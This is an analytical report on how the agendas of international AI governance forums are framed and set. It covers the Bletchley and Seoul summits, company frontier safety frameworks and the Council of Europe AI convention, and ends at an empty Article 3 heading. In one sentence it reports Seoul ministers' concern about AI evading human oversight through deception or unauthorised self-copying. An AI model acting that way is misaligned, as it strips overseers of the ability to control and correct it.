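# Industrial policy, safety and rights in international AI governance: who sets the agenda

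## Four ways to frame AI, and how a forum's agenda is set

International AI governance covers the meetings, declarations and treaties through which governments try to agree on how states and companies should build, use and control artificial intelligence. No single institution runs it. Governments discuss it at a series of AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, in United Nations bodies, in regional organisations that write treaties, and in blocs such as the G20 and BRICS (a group of emerging economies founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China and later joined by South Africa and others). The agendas of these meetings can differ greatly. Delegates at one may spend two days on how to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities, while delegates at another ask how a poor country can get computing power at all. Who decides what each meeting is about?

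Long before AI, scholars of politics and communication used two concepts to study versions of this question. Agenda-setting means deciding which questions a forum takes up and which it leaves out, before debate begins. Framing means presenting an issue so that one definition of the problem and one kind of remedy seem the natural ones.

### Framing and agenda-setting

According to *Framing* (Entman, 1993), a speaker or writer frames a situation by picking some aspects of it and making them salient, meaning easier to notice and remember. Doing so can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American news, which presented civil wars abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned their actions as atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. A text need not do all four, and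 one sentence may do several.

Entman cited an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safer programme was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it. Only 22 percent did when it was described as leaving 400 people to die, which is the same outcome. The result may not apply to diplomats, who have instructions from their capitals, and Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it affects readers. His point about omission applies better to them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American elites debated whether to go to war at once or try sanctions first, with war likely later. Hardly anyone raised negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and critics who did were outside the debate.

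That is close to an older claim about power. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the most fundamental political conflict is over what to fight about (cited in Baumgartner, *Agenda Setting in Comparative Perspective*). In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz complained that students of local politics looked for power only where someone made a decision. Those scholars had missed "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures.

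Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept was suggestive but had never become a working tool, because it did not distinguish covert control by somebody from a general bias that nobody in particular had arranged. The objection matters for AI declarations because any text of a few pages leaves out nearly everything. An omission is evidence of agenda control only if somebody had asked for the missing item, or if it appeared in an earlier draft or an earlier summit's text. Even then, the omission could result from diplomatic habit rather than a deliberate deletion by the host.

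The chair of a meeting is the most obvious candidate for deliberate control of its agenda. Most of the evidence comes from the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which passes from one member state to the next every six months. Tallberg (2003), in *The Agenda-Shaping Powers of the EU Council Presidency*, argued against sceptics who had described the presidency as responsibility without power, and separated three things a chair can do: bring new issues forward (agenda-setting), give more or less weight to issues already there (agenda-structuring), and keep issues off the table (agenda exclusion). Tallberg supported this argument with illustrative cases, mainly from six presidencies between 1999 and 2001. *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency* provides quantitative evidence, based on the monthly meeting time of the Council's working parties from 1995 to 2014. A considerable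 part of the variation in attention to a policy area followed the change of presidency, although each chair also inherited business from the one before.

An AI summit host has more freedom than that. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), which drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, reported that the host sets the agenda and has typically chosen the guests. It found that each summit's main focus had largely followed the host's national priorities. The summits had no permanent secretariat to hold a host to the previous year's theme.

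### Innovation, safety, rights and development

Four framings recur in these forums. The innovation framing treats AI chiefly as an industry to build, finance, export and adopt. Its usual advocates are technology companies, investors and economics ministries. Its remedy is industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries at home through subsidies, public investment, procurement, trade deals or lighter rules. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) analysed fourteen texts that leading AI executives published between 2017 and 2025 and found a common pattern in which the executive concedes a risk and then offers more technology as the answer. The sample is small, and Pérez-Urbina stresses that the executives' views ranged widely, so the pattern describes a style of argument rather than an agreed position.

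The safety framing starts from serious harm, above all from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which someone must test and contain. Many of its advocates are scientists. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026)

 gives as an example the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring senior researchers together on extreme risks and press for international safety standards. Government testing institutes and some frontier developers argue in similar terms.

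A framing also affects who seems to belong in a forum. Velasco and colleagues want the summits to keep their focus on the most advanced systems, so they propose a core track for countries with strong AI capabilities, expertise or regulation. The leading AI companies would also have a place in it, perhaps as observers. Two of the proposal's thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind. The provisional list for the core track has fifteen countries and the European Union, and none of the fifteen is in Africa or Latin America. Other countries would join a second track on AI in the public interest. The proposal follows reasonably from its focus on advanced systems, since the builders of a dangerous model know most about it, but a government that cares mainly about access to AI would be unlikely to start from that focus.

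Under the rights framing, AI is mainly a threat to people's legal rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. Human rights organisations, data protection authorities and many academic lawyers take this view, and they ask for enforceable duties and remedies that people harmed by AI can use. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) describes one such effort, the Munich Convention, a draft treaty on AI, data and human rights that an international group of scholars began in July 2024.

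The development framing presents AI as a resource that poorer countries lack fair access to. It is advanced mainly by governments of the Global South, the developing and emerging countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. They ask for national AI capacity and often for digital sovereignty, a state's claim to control the data, infrastructure and rules of technology on its own territory. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) express this framing as three questions in *For People, Planet, and Progress*: how to bring AI to the people who are hardest to reach, who controls the resources that AI development depends on, and how rules can serve developing countries when the leading developers of frontier models have so much influence over them.

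### One contract under four framings

Suppose a foreign company offers a low-income country a data centre outside the capital and a chatbot that answers citizens' questions about benefits, clinics and land titles. The government provides land, a tax holiday and cheap electricity. Applying Entman's four functions produces four quite different accounts of this contract.

| Framing | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
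|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation | The country adopts AI too slowly | Scarce capital, slow permits, unclear rules | Delay wastes growth and jobs | Tax relief, public contracts, lighter rules |
| Safety | The system may fail, or attackers may misuse it, on a national scale | No independent body has tested it | Launching it untested is reckless | Tests before launch, incident reports, a means of shutdown |
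| Rights | A wrong answer may cost someone a benefit, or private records may leak | Neither company nor ministry has clear legal duties | The person suffers an injustice | Privacy law, appeal to a human official, a regulator with powers |
| Development | The country rents a service that it cannot build or inspect | Computing power, data and skills sit abroad | The dependence is unfair | Local ownership, training, open models, national control of data |

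Much depends on which facts each account includes. The data centre will use local water and grid electricity. For an investor, these are inputs that the state should secure. A development ministry may see a local burden that produces revenue for a foreign owner, and a rights lawyer will ask whether residents have a legal claim to the water or a right to a hearing. The water may never come up in a safety discussion of the model. Writing about India, Singh and colleagues argue that governments should build sustainability conditions into policy before the data centres arrive. None of the four remedies in the table includes this demand.

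If the chatbot answers well in English but badly in the country's main languages, a safety evaluator finds a gap in the tests, a rights lawyer finds unequal treatment, and the company may see a market it has yet to reach. Singh and colleagues include an essay that takes the development view beyond the usual call for better datasets by asking who produces the language, who digitises it and who takes part in making the data.

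### Where the framings overlap

A government can adopt more than one of these four frames at once. Most large states, for example, want both safety rules and subsidies. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, distinguishes a government's "power of the pen", mainly mandatory rules, from its "power of the purse", which covers procurement, tax policy and research grants. The same government can use both at once. In the Seoul Declaration of 2024, governments called for safety, innovation and inclusivity together (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025).

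Mentioning AI's opportunities and risks together is close to standard wording, so it reveals little about a forum's priorities. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found this pairing in the agreed texts of many forums. The remedy that a text proposes after the pairing is a better guide to priorities.

Development claims are the hardest to place, because they can serve either rights or industrial policy. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development* treats development as a human right and argues that any legal framework for AI should include it. But a demand for local computing power may also be a plan to favour a national company, and a government that wants its citizens' data kept in the country may alarm local privacy groups, who fear how the government would use it. When classifying a development claim, it helps to ask who could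 enforce what it promises and who would receive the money.

Shared vocabulary can also hide a political divide. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two AI resolutions without a vote, one promoted by the United States and the other by China. Both concerned AI's benefits for development, but Natorski reports that the American text drew its first sponsors mostly from Europe and other developed countries, and the Chinese text from developing countries in Africa, Asia and the Middle East. Two separate groups of supporting states then formed, with around 70 and 80 members.

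### The forums and the force of their texts

The AI summit series has no founding charter, and each host government invites whom it chooses. UN bodies such as the General Assembly and UNESCO are open to almost every state, and UN officials help shape their agendas. Treaty organisations have standing procedures for writing binding conventions. One example is the Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Blocs such as BRICS and the G20 have limited membership and a rotating chair. They work by consensus, so one determined member can delay agreement on a sentence.

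Many of these processes are multistakeholder, with companies, civil society and experts taking part alongside governments. But Natorski concludes that states keep the decisive say over the agenda, negotiation and implementation. This conclusion is based on public documents, observation at meetings and a few interviews, which are good evidence of formal authority but weaker evidence of what companies may have achieved in conversations before the formal stage began.

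The legal force of the result varies too. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* defines a treaty as a written instrument under international law by which states or international organisations intend to create legal rights and duties. Governments often call a document a "declaration" to signal that they are only stating shared aspirations and do not intend to create such rights and duties. A declaration can still be binding, however. The 1984 Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a treaty, and parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights may have become binding later as customary law. The declarations of the AI summits are non-binding, and the voluntary commitments companies make there are public promises that no court or regulator can enforce. A treaty does bind its parties, but it may require little of them if its wording is loose.

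### Four points at which an agenda shows

Outsiders rarely see the conversations in which officials settle an agenda, but they can observe the results at four points. One is the theme the host chooses, which is often visible in the summit's name and the titles of its working groups. According to Velasco and colleagues, a host that decides alone may get decisive results but serve its own national interests, while a very open process may lose focus. They propose that three successive hosts plan together.

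A company or group may also have platform access, meaning that it is present where the agenda is made or shown, through invitations, speaking slots, closed meetings, sponsorship or exhibition space. Guest lists and programmes are usually public, unlike closed meetings. Presence alone does not establish influence, let alone regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the public rules meant to govern it.

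The agreed text is easier to study but also easy to misread, because a long list of signatories does not prove that the host succeeded. The reason is what Bachrach and Baratz, borrowing from the political scientist Carl Friedrich, call the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills it already likes will see them all pass, but this does not prove that the president has power over Congress. A host may likewise have cut the draft down in advance to what the most reluctant government would sign. Natorski gives an example from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, where an official recalled that the chairman guided the talks on its AI principles towards a text acceptable to the United States.

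The last stage is what governments and companies do afterwards, which may be laws, budgets, new institutions, published tests, or nothing. States use summits as a "hook" for their own announcements, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, and the United States issued its executive order on AI just before the Bletchley meeting. If a government had already prepared a measure, announcing it around the time of a summit is weak evidence that the summit caused it. The evidence is stronger when the measure follows the meeting and carries out something specific in the agreed text.

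## Bletchley Park and Seoul, 2023 to 2024: a safety agenda made with the leading AI companies

The first AI summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Five years earlier, *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts, a House of Lords committee had suggested that London host a global meeting on the ethical deployment of AI by the end of 2019. The committee was concerned with bias, data protection and the dominance of a few large technology companies, and it judged the real risks of AI to be "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. When Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called the 2023 summit, he focused it on the most powerful AI systems.

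### Why Britain chose frontier AI

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023. A week earlier, dozens of experts had warned that AI might endanger humanity, as pandemics and nuclear weapons do. In May, Sunak had also met at Downing Street with the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's London-based DeepMind. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, combined the experts' warning with business news. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, would base its European headquarters for AI development in Britain, and OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened London offices. Officials added that the AI sector already contributed £3.7 billion to the economy.

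Five days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023), Sunak told the technology industry that Britain should become the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation and the best country in the world in which to start, grow and invest in technology businesses. The three developers had promised the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. By October Sunak had combined the safety and business aims into one argument. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) presented leadership in safe AI as a way to attract "new jobs and investment".

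A safety framing can thus serve industrial policy, but the safety concern was not necessarily a pretext. The government put £100 million into a taskforce to study the risks and published its own analysis of them, including an assessment by the intelligence services. Sunak's remedy suited both aims. He said that Britain would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something not yet fully understood. Instead, government experts would test the models, so that Britain could act on the danger without placing new legal duties on the companies it hoped to attract.

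The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event, limited the focus to two kinds of risk from frontier AI. The first was misuse, such as help with a biological or cyber attack, and the second was loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to keep aligned with their values. The summit would leave misinformation, bias and discrimination, and mass automation to existing international processes and national governments, which officials argued could deal with them better.

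This is an unusually clear case of agenda exclusion because the host itself named the topics it excluded. Its reason was a division of labour. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that British officials pointed to forums such as the OECD and the G7, which mostly dealt with other aspects of AI governance. That was a fair point, as the Council of Europe was already negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. But the choice still disadvantaged advocates of the rights framing, because frontier risk got a new summit attended by heads of government and company chiefs, while the harms these advocates considered most urgent were left to existing forums.

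### The guest list

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped plan the summit as Sunak's representative, expected about 100 attendees. His reasons were the small venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). About 150 representatives came. The list of confirmed attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), dated the day before the opening, contains 120 governments and organisations besides the host.

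| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governments other than the UK | 27 | United States, China, India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Companies and related bodies | 40 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia, Alibaba, Tencent, Mistral |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | University of Oxford, Royal Society, Ada Lovelace Institute, Algorithmic Justice League |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | United Nations, UNESCO, OECD, Council of Europe |

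On these numbers industry did not dominate, but the third group is very mixed. Seventeen of its 46 entries are universities or university institutes. It also includes a British government research agency, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which builds large models and later signed the companies' safety commitments. No trade union is on the list. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 companies and related bodies, 20 of them with headquarters in the United States.

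Some businesses felt shut out as well. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) quoted executives of medium-sized listed companies who complained that only firms with the largest models could get an invitation. Model size cannot have been the only criterion, because the list includes Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, and other small firms, but the complaint fits the second day better than the first.

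On 2 November a much smaller group met in private. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists the leaders of ten countries and the European Union: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It also names ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to Axios, civil society had three representatives at the session. The statement does not list China, India, Brazil or the three African governments at the summit.

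Their priorities came up in separate roundtables that British ministers chaired that day. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries by the chairs, records talk of poverty, food supply, translation and the UN's development goals. The session with the company heads produced the summit's most concrete plan. Governments would build the capacity to test frontier models before and after release, and the companies would support independent testing of their next models. The plan was not legally binding, and Axios noted that it was unclear which models the governments would test, or when.

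The host had invited the companies as experts. It wanted them there because they knew how the models worked and could decide whether anyone else got to examine them.

### Had industry captured the conversation?

On 30 October, before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals criticised it in an open letter to Sunak. The signatories included Amnesty International, the British and American trade union federations and the European Trade Union Confederation. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes their description of the summit as a "closed door event" preoccupied with remote existential risks from systems built by "the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted the summit to discuss people whom an algorithm had fired or unfairly profiled for a loan, and they wanted the affected communities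 to have an equal seat. This omission therefore meets the test for agenda control, because the signatories had publicly asked for the missing items.

Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies, made the charge most sharply, speaking of "a complete industry capture of this conversation". Kak feared that companies would get rules that entrenched their own position, not that they would block all regulation. As one of the three civil society representatives in the closed session, Kak argued that a few firms controlled the data, chips and cloud services on which ever larger models depend. *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023) welcomes the new testing promises but calls them "fragile" until legislators write them into law, with consequences for a company whose model fails.

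Twelve of the civil society participants made a similar case in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, arguing that governments should not treat a narrow section of the AI industry as the main experts. One of the twelve was the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, so the complaint did not come only from people who thought the summit's theme was a distraction.

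Sunak had in effect replied in his October speech, when he said that the only people testing the safety of the models were the organisations developing them, and that they should not be "marking their own homework". Government had to test the models too, which required the developers' cooperation. Sunak thought Britain was the right home for a public testing institute because the companies had already trusted it with "privileged access". Velasco and colleagues also call including the leading laboratories in the summit series "crucial".

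This reply is convincing on testing, because an evaluator can do little without the model, but much less so on what should happen after a bad result. The companies have a direct interest in that decision, and a product-safety regulator or a liability lawyer may know more about it than they do. The reply also depends on Britain's choice not to legislate. A government with the legal power to demand models for inspection would have relied far less on the companies' goodwill.

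Whether this amounts to regulatory capture is harder to settle. The prime minister was listening to the companies before he announced the summit, and its main result for them was voluntary. But Britain had preferred voluntary measures well before Bletchley. *From Turing to Tomorrow* shows that in a July 2022 paper the government had already told regulators to choose guidance over new burdens and to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology. The companies may therefore have had little need to influence this policy. Many independent scientists also wanted the summit to focus on frontier AI, which makes the companies' influence on that choice difficult to isolate.

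The discussion also went beyond what the companies were comfortable with. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that several participants wanted to put voluntary commitments on a legal footing. Others suggested that governments presume some models dangerous until proven safe, or begin testing models during training. The summary also reports calls to tackle present harms as urgently as frontier risks. The Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public*, a later opinion article, links these passages to the influence of the few civil society guests. That influence was limited, because a chair's summary commits nobody and participants put off the more ambitious proposals to later summits.

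Early evidence on the voluntary approach supported Kak's position. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 on four major developers that had agreed at Bletchley to let their systems be tested before release. Nearly six months after the summit, three of them had not yet given the British institute access for that testing.

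### The Bletchley Declaration

All the governments at Bletchley, not just the eleven parties in the closed session, negotiated a broader text. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) carries the names of 28 countries and the European Union. Its signatories recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. They gave the developers of such models "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only "encourage" companies to be open about their plans.

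The declaration refers to rights early and often. The governments agreed that human rights, fairness, accountability, bias and privacy all needed attention, and called these issues "critically important". In a passage on the digital divide, they welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity. They also asked states to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. The declaration therefore covers rights, development, industrial policy and safety, but its agenda for joint work has only two items, both about safety: a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks and national policies to manage them. The declaration creates no remedy for people harmed by AI systems and promises no money or computing power to poorer states, although Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners separately announced an £80 million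 programme for responsible AI in Africa.

China's signature was the summit's main diplomatic achievement. Sunak had defended the invitation to China against critics at home, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out one of the leading AI powers. *From Turing to Tomorrow* calls the result the first major international declaration on AI safety with both American and Chinese signatures. The wording made it fairly easy to sign. The governments twice reserved room for "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and nothing in the text obliged a state to let anyone else examine its companies' models. The more specific testing plan came out of a session that China did not attend.

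### Seoul: innovation and inclusivity join safety

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, with a virtual session for leaders on the first day and a meeting of ministers on the second. Safety was the only goal named in the first summit's title, but the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) made it one of three "inter-related goals". The parties were the same ten countries and the European Union that had met behind closed doors at Bletchley.

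The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has a section for each goal and shows more fully what the two added words, "innovation" and "inclusivity", meant. Under innovation, ministers supported "AI industry ecosystems", investment, research, and the adoption of AI in manufacturing, logistics and finance. They also encouraged low-power AI chips, which suited South Korea, the host, because it has a very large chip industry. Under inclusivity, they promised to promote AI education and mentioned joint research with developing countries and linguistic diversity. Human rights come up here mainly as something AI could help protect.

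Safety was no longer the only topic at Seoul, but it still had the most precise language. Ministers said AI could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deception or by copying itself without permission. They planned to work out, with companies and others, the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit in France. The innovation and inclusivity sections have no comparable deadline. France then moved the summits further from safety and towards investment, so Seoul looks in hindsight like a halfway point.

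Twenty-seven nations and the European Union signed this ministerial statement, but China did not, according to *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, by the international law firm Freshfields. Brazil signed the Bletchley text but not this one, while India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed both. The list of signatories does not show whether a missing government refused to sign or took no part. The statement went further than Bletchley in asking governments to promote outside evaluation of models and to define danger thresholds, but fewer of the large emerging economies signed it.

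### What the companies promised, and what they did

A Chinese company did join at Seoul. Zhipu AI was among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the two host governments announced on 21 May. The others were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and xAI. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* sets out what they promised:

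- Each company would publish a safety framework explaining how it measures the severe risks of its frontier models.
- The framework would state at what point a risk becomes intolerable, and what the company would do to stay below that threshold.
- If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The companies would take advice on thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, and publish before the French summit in early 2025. The last promise is less strict than it sounds, because each company sets its own threshold. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI scientist who welcomed the commitments, said in the same press release that regulation would have to accompany them.

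The model for these frameworks came largely from the industry. Seven companies had published safety policies a few days before Bletchley, and Anthropic had issued the first version of its framework in September 2023. Seoul added a common deadline and a public list that outsiders could use to check which companies had delivered.

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, did much of this checking. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, four more companies had signed, bringing the total to 20. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had published a policy. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) still counted twelve. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, showed that 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu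 AI had published no such policy. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices. That leaves ten of the original 16 companies that published a policy as promised.

The gaps partly follow geography. The British government had advertised the commitments as a "world first" because the signatories came from so many regions, including China. Yet the index lists all three Chinese signatories and the leading French developer as having published no framework. Most of the large American developers published one, but so did Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

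It is also easier to verify that a company has published a framework than that it has followed it. To judge whether a company has respected its thresholds, an outsider needs to know what its internal tests found and which version of the framework applied at the time. Companies may revise their frameworks whenever they like. METR's *Published company policies* lists eight versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and May 2026. Revision is sensible in a fast-moving field, and the companies had endorsed it at Seoul, but it allows a developer to relax a limit it is close to reaching. The commitments give no outside body the power to object.

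The frameworks have nonetheless gained more weight than summit promises usually do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve companies' documents, notes that legislation now uses them as a source and point of reference. Velasco and colleagues also credit the commitments with laying the groundwork for the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Voluntary texts can therefore become the basis for binding ones. This supports the companies' defenders, who saw Seoul as a step towards regulation, but it also gives some force to Kak's warning, because the companies wrote the original texts.

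### The safety institutes and the scientific report

Two products of the summits, the national safety institutes and the plan for an international network of them, outlasted the safety theme. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley to test models and conduct research, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American counterpart on 1 November, which CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* counts among the summit's major tangible outcomes. The eleven parties of the leaders' session at Seoul then agreed to cooperate on safety research in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the basis for the network. Both institutes survived changes of government but were renamed. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

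The other product is the International AI Safety Report. Sunak wanted something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments, and the countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) records that Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it. An interim version was ready for Seoul, and the first full edition appeared in January 2025. Each participating country could nominate a member of the report's advisory panel. This gave China, India, Brazil and the African governments a formal part in the scientific work, which they had not had in the closed session on testing.

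## The Council of Europe convention: a rights treaty and its flexible rules for companies

The Council of Europe in Strasbourg was one forum already dealing with the harms that Britain left off the Bletchley agenda. In March 2024 its negotiators finished the first binding international treaty on AI, a framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September that year.

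The Council's mandate made rights the natural starting point for any AI treaty written there, so no host government had to choose that theme. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the process from documents and seven interviews, mostly with people who took part. A committee began studying the idea in 2019 and two years later consulted more than 200 respondents. It found broad support for a binding text, but some, particularly companies and technical experts, feared that rigid rules would stifle innovation. The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty shows that ministers took both views into account when they asked the drafters for a text based on the Council's human rights standards and "conducive to innovation".

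The Council's member states negotiated the convention with the European Union and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Five of the eleven are from the Global South, all in Latin America: Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. China and India did not take part.

### What the convention requires

The treaty binds governments, which must then regulate others. The text adopted by the Council of Europe (2024) requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The word "maintain" allows a government to rely on laws it already has. According to the explanatory report, the treaty creates no new human rights. It applies existing ones to the whole life of an AI system, from planning and data collection through testing and use to retirement. The treaty does not cover research on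 systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with rights.

Parties must implement general principles, including human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. The articles on remedies are more concrete. Suppose the government with the benefits chatbot had joined the treaty, and an official refused someone housing support because of the chatbot's wrong answer. The treaty would apply in full because the company runs the service for a ministry. The government would have to make sure that someone documents the system, that the applicant gets enough information to contest the decision, and that an authority hears complaints. It would also have to "seek to ensure" that users know they are dealing with a machine. However, a party owes remedies only to the extent that its other international obligations require them.

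The treaty requires each government to have measures to identify, prevent and reduce harm to rights, and to monitor AI systems over time. Where appropriate, governments must also require testing before first use and consider the views of people whose rights are at stake. They must assess whether some uses call for a ban, but the treaty doesn't specify any.

Each party needs at least one independent domestic body with the powers and resources to check compliance. A Conference of the Parties will bring the governments together, and each must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine a government or order it to change a law. Hoxtell expects the treaty to have some effect through the courts instead, as judges draw on its principles when they apply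 existing human rights law.

### How the rules for companies loosened

The committee's chair first proposed much stricter rules. The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022) would have applied to AI systems whether public or private actors developed and used them. It would have required governments to impose duties on providers and users of systems that posed significant risks, and it would have banned some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) still covered companies, but the December version (Council of Europe, 2023) left open whether the treaty would cover them.

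| Issue | June 2022 | January 2023 | December 2023 | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered | Covered | Three competing options | Each party chooses how to address them |
| Unacceptable uses | List of bans | No article listing bans | Proposed duty to create a means of banning uses | Duty to assess whether a ban is needed |
| Human review of AI decisions | A right | A right | Importance recognised | No mention |
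| Security exclusion | National defence only | National defence only | Defence, plus four proposals on national security | Defence and national security |

An earlier draft contained several items that the final text lacks, which is evidence of agenda control, though it is harder to say who removed each one. The list of bans was gone by January 2023, after governments and companies had sent in comments but before the negotiations began in earnest that spring. In 2022 the chair also wanted to attach a model for assessing risks to the treaty, which governments would have to follow, but the Council later published its method, HUDERIA, as a voluntary tool.

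Hoxtell reports that American negotiators said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and contractors acting on their behalf. The delegation had little domestic law to build on, because Congress was still debating how to regulate AI and President Biden's executive order applied largely to federal agencies. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position.

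The dispute was over whether the treaty would cover companies by default. The Americans wanted an "opt-in" model, in which the treaty would leave companies out unless a government chose to include them. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted an "opt-out" model, in which the treaty would cover companies unless a government exempted them. A government could leave its companies out under either model, but under an opt-out it would have had to announce that it was exempting them from a human rights treaty.

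The talks stalled in January 2024. According to *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), an analysis by the American law firm Akin Gump, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to companies. Four of the five had no vote in the Council, but the other governments badly wanted their signatures.

That same week SIIA (2024), a software industry association, and two other American technology groups wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken. They called it "reckless" to give a European body authority over American companies, and argued that binding duties could conflict with the voluntary commitments that leading AI companies had made to the White House. They also complained that five of the six companies that the EU had singled out under its digital competition law were American. Members of Congress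 took the opposite position in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, quoting the administration's own view that voluntary commitments were "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

The trade groups' letter supported the American position but probably did not create it. Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) had reported pressure from Washington to weaken the treaty seven months earlier. Companies also had little need to lobby in Strasbourg. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that took part as observers, but Hoxtell found that industry representatives said little once they saw that the treaty would create no direct obligations for them. Their attendance fell after the July 2023 draft. American companies expected no new rules from the treaty, and European ones would have to obey the EU's AI Act anyway. (Microsoft later gained a more formal relationship with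 the institution: in October 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) signed a cooperation agreement with it on human rights and AI, long after the text was final.)

### What Article 3 says

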